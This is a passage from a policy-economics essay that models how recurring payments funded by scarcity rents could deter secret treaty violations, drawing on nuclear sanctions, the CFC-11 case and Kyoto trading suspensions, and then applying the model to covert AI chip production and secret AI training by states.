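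### The cases that never happened

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, although they have failed to halt programmes already under way. On this account, the three nuclear cases, which make the threat of lost aid look nearly useless, are misleading because states that the threat deters are never punished.

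Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that required the United States to cut aid to countries trading in sensitive nuclear technology, and the government began to impose sanctions regularly. From then on, leaders who depended on American trade, aid or protection could expect to lose it if they sought a bomb. According to Miller, the states that sought one anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed fall mainly on governments unlikely to respond.

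Suppose 20 governments would start a secret weapons programme if they faced no penalty. The threat of losing American support stops 15 of them. The other five start programmes anyway, lose whatever support they had and continue. Anyone who studies only the sanctions the United States imposed will count five failures and no successes, even though the threat stopped three-quarters of the governments.

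But we would see the same five failures if the other 15 governments had never wanted a bomb. We can't tell which is true from the visible cases, so Miller compared states from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Both had begun weapons work before the American threat was well established. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium extraction plant after the United States threatened to withhold financing for civilian reactors and its wider support. Taiwan closed a research reactor under American pressure in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected with details of its secret work.

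South Korea and Taiwan risked losing more than money, because they relied on the United States for defence against neighbours that threatened them. A rupture could have left them less safe even with a bomb. Similarly, states that depend on the United States may avoid nuclear weapons because it protects them, not because they fear sanctions. Timing can partly separate these explanations, since most American alliances are older than the sanctions laws. If dependent states began fewer new programmes only after the laws passed, that would suggest the laws mattered. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in those years, and several governments were losing interest in the bomb for domestic reasons.

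Other scholars have generally found the argument persuasive. Julia MacDonald, discussing Miller's later book for ISSF, an international security research forum, called the book's emphasis on American sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing and well supported.

The three failures also fit the theory fairly well. Pakistan began its programme in 1972, before the laws existed. North Korea and Iran were hostile to the United States and had little American trade or aid to lose when they began the secret work that the United States later exposed.

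A different selection problem makes deterrence look better than it is, because researchers count only the violations that somebody has found. In early 2018, thousands of tonnes of illegal CFC-11 were reaching the air. A study of the ozone treaty at that time would still have recorded almost perfect compliance with the CFC ban, and an analyst might have credited the Fund's payments.

### Four conditions for deterring a secret breach

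The cases differ in how likely discovery was, how clearly the evidence pointed to the government, how much the state depended on the benefit, and how much it valued the forbidden activity.

| Case | Detection | Government's role | Dependence on the benefit | Value of the activity to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFC-11 | About five years late | Weak controls, no evidence of orders | Low | Low |
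| North Korea, 2002 | Good evidence of purchases, little on progress | Clear | Moderate | Very high |
| Iran, 2007 | Strong, after years of concealment | Clear | Very low | Very high |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Strong, but ignored for years | Clear | Fairly high | Very high |
| South Korea, 1976 | Early, through a foreign purchase | Clear | Very high | High, but American protection was an alternative |

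South Korea is the only country in the table that gave up nuclear weapons work under threat, and it depended unusually heavily on the United States. It had also not yet built the plant, so it had less to abandon than Pakistan did in 1990. Early detection matters partly because a government that has nearly finished a secret project has already put in most of the money and work and can soon enjoy the result, so the same threat is less likely to stop it.

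A treaty can improve some of these conditions more easily than others, by paying for monitoring and by making its benefits large enough that states come to rely on them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that civilian nuclear power attracts monitoring that can reveal weapons work and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. This may explain why states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, although they have more of the necessary skills.

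A treaty has much less control over how badly a state wants what the treaty forbids. Pakistan wanted protection from India, and losing more than 1 per cent of its national output each year did not change that. China's government had no comparable interest in cheap insulating foam.

It is hardest to tell whether a government is responsible when private firms commit the breach. Measurements at Gosan could trace emissions to two provinces but not show whether an official in Beijing knew about them. A fund could avoid the question by holding each state responsible for everything on its territory, as the Multilateral Fund does for HCFC limits. This would give governments a strong reason to police their firms, but an honest government with weak inspectors would lose money just as a government that had protected the producers would.

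## How large must a payment be, and does it matter that it comes from scarcity rents?

The payment needed to keep a state from cheating depends mainly on how profitable cheating is, how likely inspectors are to discover it, and how much the government cares about future years.

### The basic condition

Suppose a fund pays a state b every year, and the state can gain a further g a year by cheating in secret, including any compliance costs it avoids. At the end of each year, inspectors discover the cheating with probability d. If they do, both the payment and the gain end permanently. The discount factor δ is the value of a payment next year as a fraction of the same payment now, so at δ = 0.9 the state values $100 next year as much as $90 today.

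A state that cheats this year gains g for certain and risks losing all its later payments. Those payments are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). The state does better to comply if d × δb/(1 − δ) is at least as large as g. Rearranging gives the minimum payment:

b ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δd)

Suppose cheating would bring in $100 million a year, δ is 0.9, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year. The payment must then be at least $56 million a year. An honest state would receive that amount every year, which is worth about $556 million today. A cheating state would collect $156 million a year, but only for five years on average, which is also worth about $556 million today. The payment can be smaller than the gain from cheating because an honest state would keep receiving it long after a cheating state would have lost both.

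If the chance of discovery falls to 5 per cent, the minimum payment rises to $222 million. Halving the chance of discovery doubles the payment, so a fund can often save money by spending more on inspectors. Raising the chance from 5 to 10 per cent would reduce this state's minimum payment by $111 million a year.

The required payment also depends on how patient the leader is. A leader who sees a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, will value next year's payment at only 0.72 of this year's. If cheating has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, the fund would have to pay $194 million a year to deter that leader from it.

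The condition also assumes that the fund always stops paying when it discovers a violation, which the IMF's record gives little reason to expect. If the fund stops paying after only half of its discoveries and lets the state carry on after the rest, the chance of punishment halves and the minimum payment doubles, from $56 million to $111 million.

A state may also keep the benefits of cheating after the money stops, as Pakistan kept its nuclear weapons. The payment must then satisfy b ≥ g[1 + (1 − δ)/(δd)], which gives a minimum of $156 million at a 20 per cent chance of discovery. Better monitoring helps much less in this case. Even if inspectors were certain to discover the cheating within a year, the fund would have to pay $111 million, because the state could give up the fund's payments and still gain $100 million a year from cheating.

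This table gives the annual payment needed to deter cheating worth $100 million a year, with δ at 0.9:

| Chance of discovery each year | Payment and gain both end | Fund acts on half of discoveries | Gain continues after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $22 million | $44 million | $122 million |
| 20% | $56 million | $111 million | $156 million |
| 5% | $222 million | $444 million | $322 million |

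### False accusations, short suspensions and blackmail

Inspectors sometimes accuse an honest state of cheating. If f is the chance that an honest state loses its payments in a given year by mistake, and d is the chance that a cheating state loses them for any reason, the minimum payment becomes g(1 − δ + δf)/(δ(d − f)). With d at 20 per cent, increasing f from zero to 5 per cent raises the minimum from $56 million to $107 million. Mistakes reduce the value of honesty, because an honest state may lose the money anyway, and they reduce the added risk of losing it by cheating. If an honest state is as likely to lose its payments as a cheating one, no payment will deter cheating.

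A fund can limit the damage from mistakes by suspending payments for a few years instead of ending them. But a shorter suspension is also a smaller penalty for states that did cheat. Suppose that cheating stops during the suspension and the state then returns to its old position. The fund must pay $136 million a year if it suspends payments for five years, and $556 million a year if it suspends them for one. If it pays one year's money a year late, the state loses only the interest, and the required payment is about $5.6 billion a year, 100 times as much as with a permanent cut.

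Paying states more when they are more tempted to cheat also gives them a reason to appear more tempted. Suppose a state builds a factory that would raise its gain from cheating from $100 million to $200 million a year, and the fund responds by raising its payment from $56 million to $111 million. The increase is worth $500 million to the state, so building the factory pays off if it costs less than that, even if the factory never runs. A state could also demand more money every year for continuing to comply. Other states might agree to pay far more than the state would gain by cheating if the cheating would harm them enough.

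A fund can resist this by fixing payments in advance, using figures that governments can't easily change, such as population or output in a year before negotiations began. Some states will then receive more than they need and others too little. This is probably still better than a formula that rewards states for preparing to cheat.

### Paying states from the rent on a cap

In the earlier example of a capped product, 6 million units a year cost $20 each to make and sell for $50, which gives a scarcity rent of $30 a unit, or $180 million a year. A state with a 5 per cent share of the rent receives $9 million a year. It could also cheat by secretly making units and selling them for the same $50.

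Let Q be the number of legal units, s the state's share, q the number of covert units and m the rent on each unit. The payment is smQ and the gain from cheating is mq. Putting these into the basic condition gives smQ ≥ mq(1 − δ)/(δd). The rent per unit appears on both sides, so it cancels:

sQ ≥ q(1 − δ)/(δd)

With a 5 per cent share and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the payment deters covert output of up to 9 per cent of Q, or 540,000 units. Selling that many units would earn $16.2 million a year. If stronger demand doubled the rent to $60 a unit, the same sales would earn $32.4 million, but the state's share would also double, to $18 million, so the limit would still be 540,000 units.

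A cap makes smuggling more profitable, but this does not undermine enforcement if the fund pays out the scarcity rent, because the payments rise too. Payments from a fund with a fixed budget do not adjust in this way. When HCFC prices rose in China and some foam makers went back to CFC-11, the Multilateral Fund's grants did not rise to match.

The price cancels out, but deterrence still depends on the size of the cap. If the treaty tightened its cap to 3 million units, a 5 per cent share would deter only 270,000 covert units, however high the price went. A hidden factory making 400,000 units a year would not be worth the risk under the looser cap but would be under the tighter one.

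The shares also cannot total more than 100 per cent. With twenty equal members, the fund can deter each of them from secretly producing up to 9 per cent of the cap. With a hundred, each receives 1 per cent and the limit falls to 1.8 per cent. The fund could give larger shares to the few states able to make the product, but that would give other states a reason to acquire that ability.

The cancellation is exact only if covert units earn the same margin as legal ones, but hidden factories are often small and inefficient. If a covert unit costs $35 to make, it earns half the legal margin and the limit doubles to 18 per cent of the cap. If the price then rises to $80, the covert unit earns three-quarters of the legal margin and the limit falls to 12 per cent, because a higher price helps inefficient smugglers proportionally more than it helps the fund.

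The government receives the payments, but a private firm may receive the profit from covert sales. A government that gains little from its firms' cheating should be easier to deter. But the firm loses nothing when the fund stops paying the government, so the payments prevent covert sales only if officials can find and punish the firm.

### Strategic gains and a shrinking pool

A state may want covert units for its own use, for example in its armed forces. If it values them at $100 million a year, the fund would have to pay it $56 million, or 31 per cent of the $180 million pool. The military value of the units does not depend on their market price, so in this case a higher price enlarges the pool without raising the payment required. If the rent doubled to $60 a unit, the same payment would take up 15 per cent of the pool.

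If the state kept receiving the benefit after losing its payments, the fund would need $156 million, which is 86 per cent of the original pool and would leave little for anyone else. A lasting strategic gain that a state need win only once requires a separate calculation.

Covert sales also lower the price, which reduces the rent that finances the fund. Suppose buyers would take 10 million units at $20 and 6 million at $50, with demand falling steadily in between. An extra 540,000 units would lower the price by about $4 and shrink the pool from $180 million to $156 million. The cheating state would lose some of its own share and earn less on its covert sales. With these losses included, the fund can deter covert output of up to about 730,000 units, or 12 per cent of the cap, rather than 540,000.

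The other members would together lose about $23 million a year. One state's cheating does not make it more attractive for others to cheat for profit, because their own covert sales would also earn less at the lower price. But it does make cheating for military reasons more attractive, because the payments shrink while the military benefit stays the same. A recession or a cheap substitute would have the same effect. If demand fell below the cap, the rent would disappear and the fund would have nothing to pay out.

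### Deposits

States could also put up the money themselves. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) proposes that each country pay a deposit to a neutral institution before a treaty takes effect. If every country pays, those that do their agreed share get their deposits back and the others forfeit theirs. If any country refuses to pay, the institution returns all the deposits and the scheme does not start.

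The deposit must be larger than what a country would save by breaking its promise. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $10 and brings it $4 in benefits. If its agreed share is 10 million tonnes, it would save a net $60 million by doing nothing. With any deposit above $60 million, it does better to make the cuts, whatever other countries do.

The institution only has to refuse to return money it already holds, which Gerber and Wichardt think is far easier than collecting fines. They would also put the burden of proof on the country that wants its deposit back. This would work well for closing a known factory. But a government can't prove that it has no hidden factories, so the institution would still need inspectors to enforce a ban on secret production.

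When discovery is uncertain, the deposit has to be larger. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, a state that could gain $100 million a year by cheating must have at least $500 million at stake. A $500 million deposit that earns interest differs from a promise of $56 million a year mainly in who provides the money. Both give the state the same incentive, because at δ = 0.9 the future payments are worth $500 million.

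A deposit also ties up money that a country may need in order to comply. In the emissions example, the country must find $100 million for the cuts and another $60 million for the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt acknowledge that an ambitious treaty may fail because its members can't afford both. They suggest working in steps, with the institution returning the deposits each year so that countries can use them again.

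The published version of Gerber and Wichardt's proposal, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), has the institution refund each country's deposit as soon as that country has contributed its share. That would make countries more willing to pay, but a country would then have nothing at stake if inspectors later found a secret breach.

A fund could create deposits out of scarcity rents by holding back every payment for five years and adding interest. A cheating state would then lose five years of accumulated payments as well as all its future ones. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, this would reduce the minimum payment from $56 million to $33 million a year. For a state with a 5 per cent share, it would raise the covert output that the fund can deter from 9 to 15 per cent of the cap. The drawback is that governments would have to join a treaty that pays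 them nothing for five years.

### Refunding clubs

Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubt that countries would abandon a treaty because one refused to pay a deposit. The others would be better off going ahead without that country, so their threat to abandon the treaty isn't credible. When the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, almost all the other members stayed.

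In their alternative, any group of countries can form a club. Members pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. Each year the fund pays out part of its money, divided among members according to their emissions cuts and adjusted by a weight for each country. Suppose two members with equal weights each cut 50 million tonnes and share $100 million equally. If one had cut only 40 million, it would have received $44 million and the other $56 million.

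Under this formula, a country loses a little money for a small shortfall and more for a larger one. Lenders often relent when they have to decide whether a breach is serious enough to punish, and the formula removes that decision. But the formula depends on accurate figures, and the model assumes that countries know one another's costs and normal emissions. If the second member cut 40 million tonnes and falsely reported 50 million, it would still receive $50 million, about $6 million of it at the expense of its honest partner.

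Gersbach and colleagues estimate that a $2.64 trillion fund could sustain a club of all twelve world regions in their model. The club would close about half the gap between emissions without cooperation and the best possible outcome, and limit warming to about 2.4°C. They put the fund's cost at 0.326 per cent of world GDP, but other figures in the paper imply annual world output of about $81 trillion, which would make the fund about 3.3 per cent of one year's output. The smaller percentage probably refers to ten years of output, since the model runs in ten-year periods.

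Raising this much in advance would be hard. Countries could pay smaller fees every few years, but then they would have to agree to continue each time. They could also borrow their fees from the fund, but their refunds would then go towards repaying the loans. Some countries might end up owing money, which would give them a reason to leave.

Scarcity rents could fill the fund without deposits or loans. In earlier work, Gersbach and Winkler considered financing the fund with emission tax revenue. The 2021 paper relies only on initial fees because countries might not want to give up control over their taxes. The countries where the factories are would have a similar objection to an international auction of production permits, since their firms or treasuries would otherwise keep much of the rent.

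### When Kyoto suspended the right to sell allowances

States lost access to scarcity rents under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997. The treaty limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012 and gave each one allowances equal to its limit. Countries that emitted less could sell their surplus. An allowance cost almost nothing to issue and had a price only because the treaty limited emissions, so nearly all of the price was scarcity rent. Formerly communist countries had very large surpluses because their industries had shrunk since 1990.

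To trade, a country had to meet several accounting rules, including having a reliable national system for estimating its emissions. Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports every year. The enforcement branch of the treaty's Compliance Committee could suspend a country's right to trade. It did so for six countries in the first period, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database, and the 2011 and 2012 editions of the *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*, published by the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC).

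| Country | Suspended | Restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10 months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

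All six regained the right to trade. Five had lost it because of weaknesses in their systems for estimating emissions, and they generally recovered it by submitting a plan and reporting progress on it. The branch checked their work. It refused Lithuania's June 2012 request for reinstatement in July because the problem persisted, and restored the country's rights only after experts visited in September.

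Croatia's case took much longer because the country disputed the experts' calculation of how many allowances it should have. It appealed to the full conference of the treaty's members in January 2010 and declined to submit a plan in the meantime. The conference took up the appeal that year but did not finish considering it. Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011, accepted the experts' figure that December, and could trade again six weeks later.

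The governments evidently cared about the money. Romania had hoped to earn about €1.5 billion from sales, and the head of its environment agency resigned two days after the suspension, according to AFP's *Romanian official quits after carbon market suspension* (2011). Bulgaria was counting on sales to reduce its budget deficit. Novinite's *Bulgaria Back in Emissions Trade Game as It Regains Kyoto Accreditation* reports expected revenue of more than 200 million leva (about €100 million), while Energia.gr's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading* gives €250 million. The suspension also stopped 132 Bulgarian companies from trading, though they had no control over the government's statistics.

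The cost of the suspensions is less clear. The countries kept their allowances, so in principle the suspensions only delayed sales. Romania Insider's *Romania loses EUR 3 billion from carbon emissions trading* (2015) reports that Romania still had 515 million surplus allowances in 2012, worth about €3 billion at €6 each. But Romania had missed earlier chances to sell because it had no law on selling them, according to Actmedia's *Romania risks losing 1.5 billion euro*. By the time it passed one, the price had halved and buyers were hard to find. The suspension covered ten of the last sixteen months of the trading period, so it was probably a contributing cause of the loss rather than the main one.

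Ukraine lost less because it had sold allowances and received the money before the branch suspended it. It had sold more than 100 million since 2009, more than any other developed country, according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012). The flaws that led to its suspension were in its estimates for the years before 2008.

Kyoto was an easy case for the basic condition. Experts read every country's reports, so they were likely to discover a weak accounting system. Hiring statisticians costs very little compared with hundreds of millions of euros in sales, so the countries gained almost nothing by not complying. Four of the six were also EU members, which gave them other reasons to keep proper accounts. The suspensions suggest that even a short interruption can get governments to fix a cheap and visible problem, but they provide no evidence about whether it would deter secret,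 profitable cheating.

Discovery was also slow. Of the 38 reviews of countries' 2010 reports, 18 came out more than a year after the reports were due. The enforcement branch sometimes had too few members present to make decisions, which delayed its preliminary finding against Ukraine.

The penalty meant much less to countries with nothing to sell. Kazakhstan had a limit for the treaty's second period, from 2013 to 2020, but never set up the electronic registry it needed for trading. The branch declared it ineligible in June 2019. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Kazakhstan under the Kyoto Protocol* reports that Kazakhstan submitted a plan the following January and that the committee's chairman noted shortcomings in it. UNFCCC's *Decision on the Questions of Implementation with Respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) records that the branch found Kazakhstan ineligible again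 in January 2021 over the same issues. Kazakhstan had never qualified to trade, so the decisions took away nothing it already had.

Ukraine came before the enforcement branch again in 2016, this time because it had no national registry. The branch could not tell whether Ukraine had met its emissions target for the first period. Almost five years after that period ended, Ukraine showed that it had met the target (UNFCCC 2017).

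*Emission trading*, a comparison of three trading schemes, describes the EU's enforcement as vastly more potent than Kyoto's. It also argues that the effect of enforcement depends on whether members can leave. A European power station cannot leave the EU's scheme, but a country could leave Kyoto, as Canada did. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011, after the treaty's experts had pointed to problems in meeting its commitments. A payment therefore has to make a state better off complying than either cheating or leaving the treaty.

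### Who should receive a forfeited share?

If a fund stops paying a state with a 5 per cent share of a $180 million pool, it must decide what to do with $9 million a year. It could divide the money among the other members, as a refunding club does automatically. With nineteen other members, each would gain about $470,000 a year, and so would have a reason to look for cheating and to object when a powerful member tried to protect an ally.

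They would also have a reason to find innocent states guilty, especially when a few states hold large shares. Suppose three states receive 30 per cent each and several small ones share the rest. Expelling one of the large states would bring each of the other two an extra $23 million a year, a rise of 43 per cent. If that temptation raised the chance of a false accusation from zero to 5 per cent a year, the payment needed to keep an honest state honest would almost double.

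Governments have faced similar conflicts of interest before. In 1995, several of the governments demanding strict limits on Russia's exports of ozone-depleting chemicals were its competitors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, suspending Ukraine removed the largest seller from the market, which can only have helped other countries with surplus allowances.

One safeguard is to keep the people who decide cases separate from the governments that would benefit. Members of Kyoto's Compliance Committee served as individuals, could not discuss a pending case with the accused country, and had to report any attempt to approach them. But the treaty did not cover travel costs for all of them, and the committee warned that this funding was essential for their full independence. Members whose governments pay for their travel may find it harder to ignore those governments' wishes.

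The enforcement branch could also disagree with the experts who brought a case. In 2012 it rejected one of two corrections they had recommended to Slovakia's emissions figures. It found Slovakia in breach of the accounting rules but let the country keep its right to trade. After Bulgaria's case, the branch had warned that the expert reviews had systemic problems, including inconsistency, and that these needed urgent attention. A fund that cuts off large payments permanently would need at least this much protection against error.

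The fund could also hold the forfeited money in reserve while the accused state appeals. The other members would gain nothing from a hasty decision, and the fund could repay an innocent state in full. It should not repay a guilty state just because the cheating has stopped, since the only penalty would then be a delay in payment.

After a failed appeal, the fund still has to spend the money it withheld. If it goes to the inspectors, they gain from finding breaches, unless their budget is fixed in advance. The fund could instead give it to an outside cause, such as vaccination. No member would then profit from a conviction, but members would lose a financial reason to look for cheating or to insist on punishing it.

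## Could payments from AI chip rents deter covert chip production or AI training?

No treaty caps global AI chip production, and no fund collects scarcity rent on the chips or pays it out to governments. Predictions about such payments therefore rest on arithmetic, the record of other treaties and proposals that no government has adopted. Judging by the arithmetic, the threat of losing payments seems fairly likely to deter a state tempted to make extra chips and sell them. It seems much less likely to deter a state that hopes to train a powerful AI system in secret, because that state may expect to gain more than all the payments it would lose.

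### What existing proposals offer and threaten

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on AI much smarter than people, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, the computing jobs that create AI models. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. Researchers compare AI hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $31,000 in 2025.

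If the coalition found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The list does not include withholding payments. The main reward for joining is permission to make and own AI chips under supervision, which outsiders are denied. The coalition could also limit annual chip production, but only to stop states from building up capacity they could use after leaving the treaty.

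An earlier plan, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), suggests that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity, help building their own expertise, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing advanced AI hardware and software. It would presumably lose the cash too, but O'Keefe does not describe regular payments that stop after a breach. He also notes that arms control bodies are often short of money and that his plan would need a reliable source of funds, which chip rents might provide.

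Other proposals use benefits mainly to attract members. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes distributing the gains from a joint AI project to every country that signed, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes shared resources as a reason for states behind the frontier to join. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a state could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its AI regulation. This condition is much like the Multilateral Fund's, except that the state would lose chips instead of money.

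Neither Scher and colleagues nor O'Keefe proposes a fund that pays states every year and withholds the money from cheats. Researchers have given more attention to catching violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which include caps on chip production. None of the measures it lists, which range from satellite surveillance to remote kill switches, is a withheld payment, but it covers only technical measures. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that they did not work out what response to a violation would deter the next one.

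The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which imagines a deal between the United States and China, considers cap-and-trade for consumer chips if their production seems likely to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The cap would create a scarcity rent as a side effect, and a government or treaty body could collect that rent by auctioning permits to companies.

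### A secret chip factory

A state making advanced AI chips in secret would need equipment that very few companies sell. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. The main qualification is that China, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, has an emerging supply chain of its own, so foreign suppliers could tell inspectors less about what it was building.

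Chip plants also take years to build. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, and it had American subsidies and didn't have to hide the plant. If governments dismantled the existing supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI.

This delay makes a secret factory easier to deter. In the basic model, deterring a state that could gain $100 million a year by cheating took a payment of $56 million a year, assuming a 20 per cent annual chance of discovery. If the state must first spend five years building the factory, it has only a one-in-three chance of finishing undetected, and the profits come later, so they are worth less to it today. The minimum payment then falls to about $11 million a year, even if construction costs nothing. With a 5 per cent annual chance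 of discovery, the minimum payment falls from $222 million to $102 million a year.

Inspectors could look for evidence of a covert chip factory well before it opened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking purchases of raw materials and components, and where specialists work. It estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chipmaking. A country short of these people would struggle to build a modern chip industry even if it obtained the machines.

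Because chipmaking equipment is hard to replace, paying the countries that sell it might be a better use of the fund's money. The Netherlands has little reason to make AI chips in secret, but it loses business whenever it refuses to let ASML export a machine. A share of the rent could compensate it for refusing, and the fund could withhold that share if the Netherlands allowed unauthorised sales. These sales would need close monitoring because a machine can produce chips for many years, whereas a chip usually wears out or becomes obsolete within a few. For this reason, the MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires the coalition's leaders to agree on every transfer of chipmaking equipment.

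### Extra chips from a legal factory

A factory that already has permission to make AI chips is a more realistic source of covert production. It has the machines and staff, and its heavy electricity use would not look suspicious. It might make chips it doesn't declare, or divert declared chips to a buyer who had no right to them.

Inspectors at least know where these factories are. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and halt production wherever they cannot. Several companies handle parts of the same chip, so inspectors could compare their records. If memory makers had delivered parts for a million chips but the final assembler had declared 900,000, someone would have to explain the difference. The comparison would not show whether the government knew about the discrepancy.

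Public records already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million. No treaty currently requires owners to register their chips, so an untraced chip isn't evidence of a violation. But a treaty would begin with some chips unaccounted for, and tracking new production would not find them.

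The fund would also have to decide whom to pay. If a company secretly sells chips and keeps the profit, withholding money from its government punishes the company only indirectly. The fund could instead pay the manufacturer part of the money, a year or two in arrears and only after an audit. Russia's chemical producers similarly received most of their compensation after inspectors verified that all the plants had closed. Verifying chip production would be harder, because a chip factory keeps running and each year's output needs a new check.

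Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem because many governments, including China's, do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty's rules and accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might still object to an international fund that paid Taiwan's government every year.

### A small producer and a large one

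When a state's motive for cheating is money, deterrence depends on its share of the rent compared with the number of chips it could secretly sell. The price of chips cancels out, as in the earlier example of a capped product.

Suppose a treaty caps production at 5 million chips a year and this raises the price by $20,000 a chip. The fund collects $100 billion a year. Two countries each receive 1 per cent, or $1 billion. One legally makes 100,000 chips a year and the other 4.5 million.

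| | Small producer | Large producer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal output | 100,000 | 4.5 million |
| Covert output deterred at a 20% chance of discovery | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| As a share of legal output | 90% | 2% |
| Covert output deterred at a 5% chance of discovery | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| As a share of legal output | 23% | 0.5% |

The payment deters the same number of covert chips in both countries. The small producer would have to almost double its output to make 90,000 covert chips, which it could hardly do without new equipment. The large producer could reach that number by hiding one chip in fifty. To deter it from hiding one in ten, the fund would have to raise its share to 5 per cent.

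A formula based on population would worsen the mismatch, because Taiwan has only about 0.3 per cent of the world's people. With that share of the payments, Taiwan would have a reason to comply only if it could hide no more than 27,000 chips a year.

A large producer has more to lose than its payment. The treaty could suspend its right to make chips, which would cost it the ordinary profits on 4.5 million legal sales. But this would also cut off 90 per cent of the world's supply, so other members would be under great pressure to relent, much as the IMF finds it hard to stop lending to a country that owes it billions. A smaller penalty may deter more if members would actually impose it.

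The limits are also lower if the state wants the chips for its own use. If its armed forces value each covert chip at $60,000 above its production cost, compared with a rent of $20,000, the 90,000-chip limit falls to 30,000.

### A prize that a state needs to win only once

Covert chip sales bring in money every year. Secret AI training may instead lead to one large gain, such as a system that gives its owner a lasting military or economic advantage. A state that succeeds may not care that its payments then stop.

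Suppose a state receives b at the start of each year, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. An honest state expects payments worth b/(1 − δ), or 10b, including this year's. A cheating state needs T years to finish its project, and inspectors have a chance d of discovering the project in each of those years. Payments end once the project is discovered or finished. The state wins a prize worth G, net of the project's costs, only if it finishes undiscovered.

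A cheating state values next year's payment at x = δ(1 − d), because it has to wait for the money and might be caught first. With d at 20 per cent, x is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The state collects T payments if it remains undetected, and then the prize, so it does better to comply if:

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b(1 + x + … + x^(T−1)) + x^T × G

The sum in brackets equals (1 − x^T)/(1 − x). Rearranging gives the largest prize that the payments can deter:

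G ≤ b × [1/(1 − δ) − (1 − x^T)/(1 − x)]/x^T

Suppose a project takes three years and has a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year. A cheating state expects payments worth (1 + 0.72 + 0.72²)b, or about 2.24b, while an honest state expects 10b, so cheating means giving up 7.76b. The state values the prize today at 0.72³G, or 0.373G. The payments therefore deter cheating only if G is less than 7.76b/0.373, or about 21 annual payments. If the project takes one year, the state gives up 9b for 0.72G, and the limit is 12.5 annual payments.

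| Chance of discovery each year | One-year project | Three-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 payments | 92 payments |
| 20% | 12.5 payments | 21 payments |
| 5% | 10.5 payments | 12 payments |
| None | 10 payments | 10 payments |

Even with no inspectors, the payments deter a state from pursuing a prize worth less than 10b, because a state that wins it gives up the income it would have received by complying. This protection disappears if the state can hide its success and keep collecting payments. Each limit then falls by ten payments, to 11 for the three-year project at a 20 per cent chance of discovery and to 2.5 for the one-year project.

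A state receiving $1 billion a year would therefore resist a prize worth up to about $21 billion if its project took three years and had a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. A major power receiving a fifth of the $100 billion fund would resist one worth up to about $416 billion, which is less than half of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals would probably value the prize at more than $416 billion.

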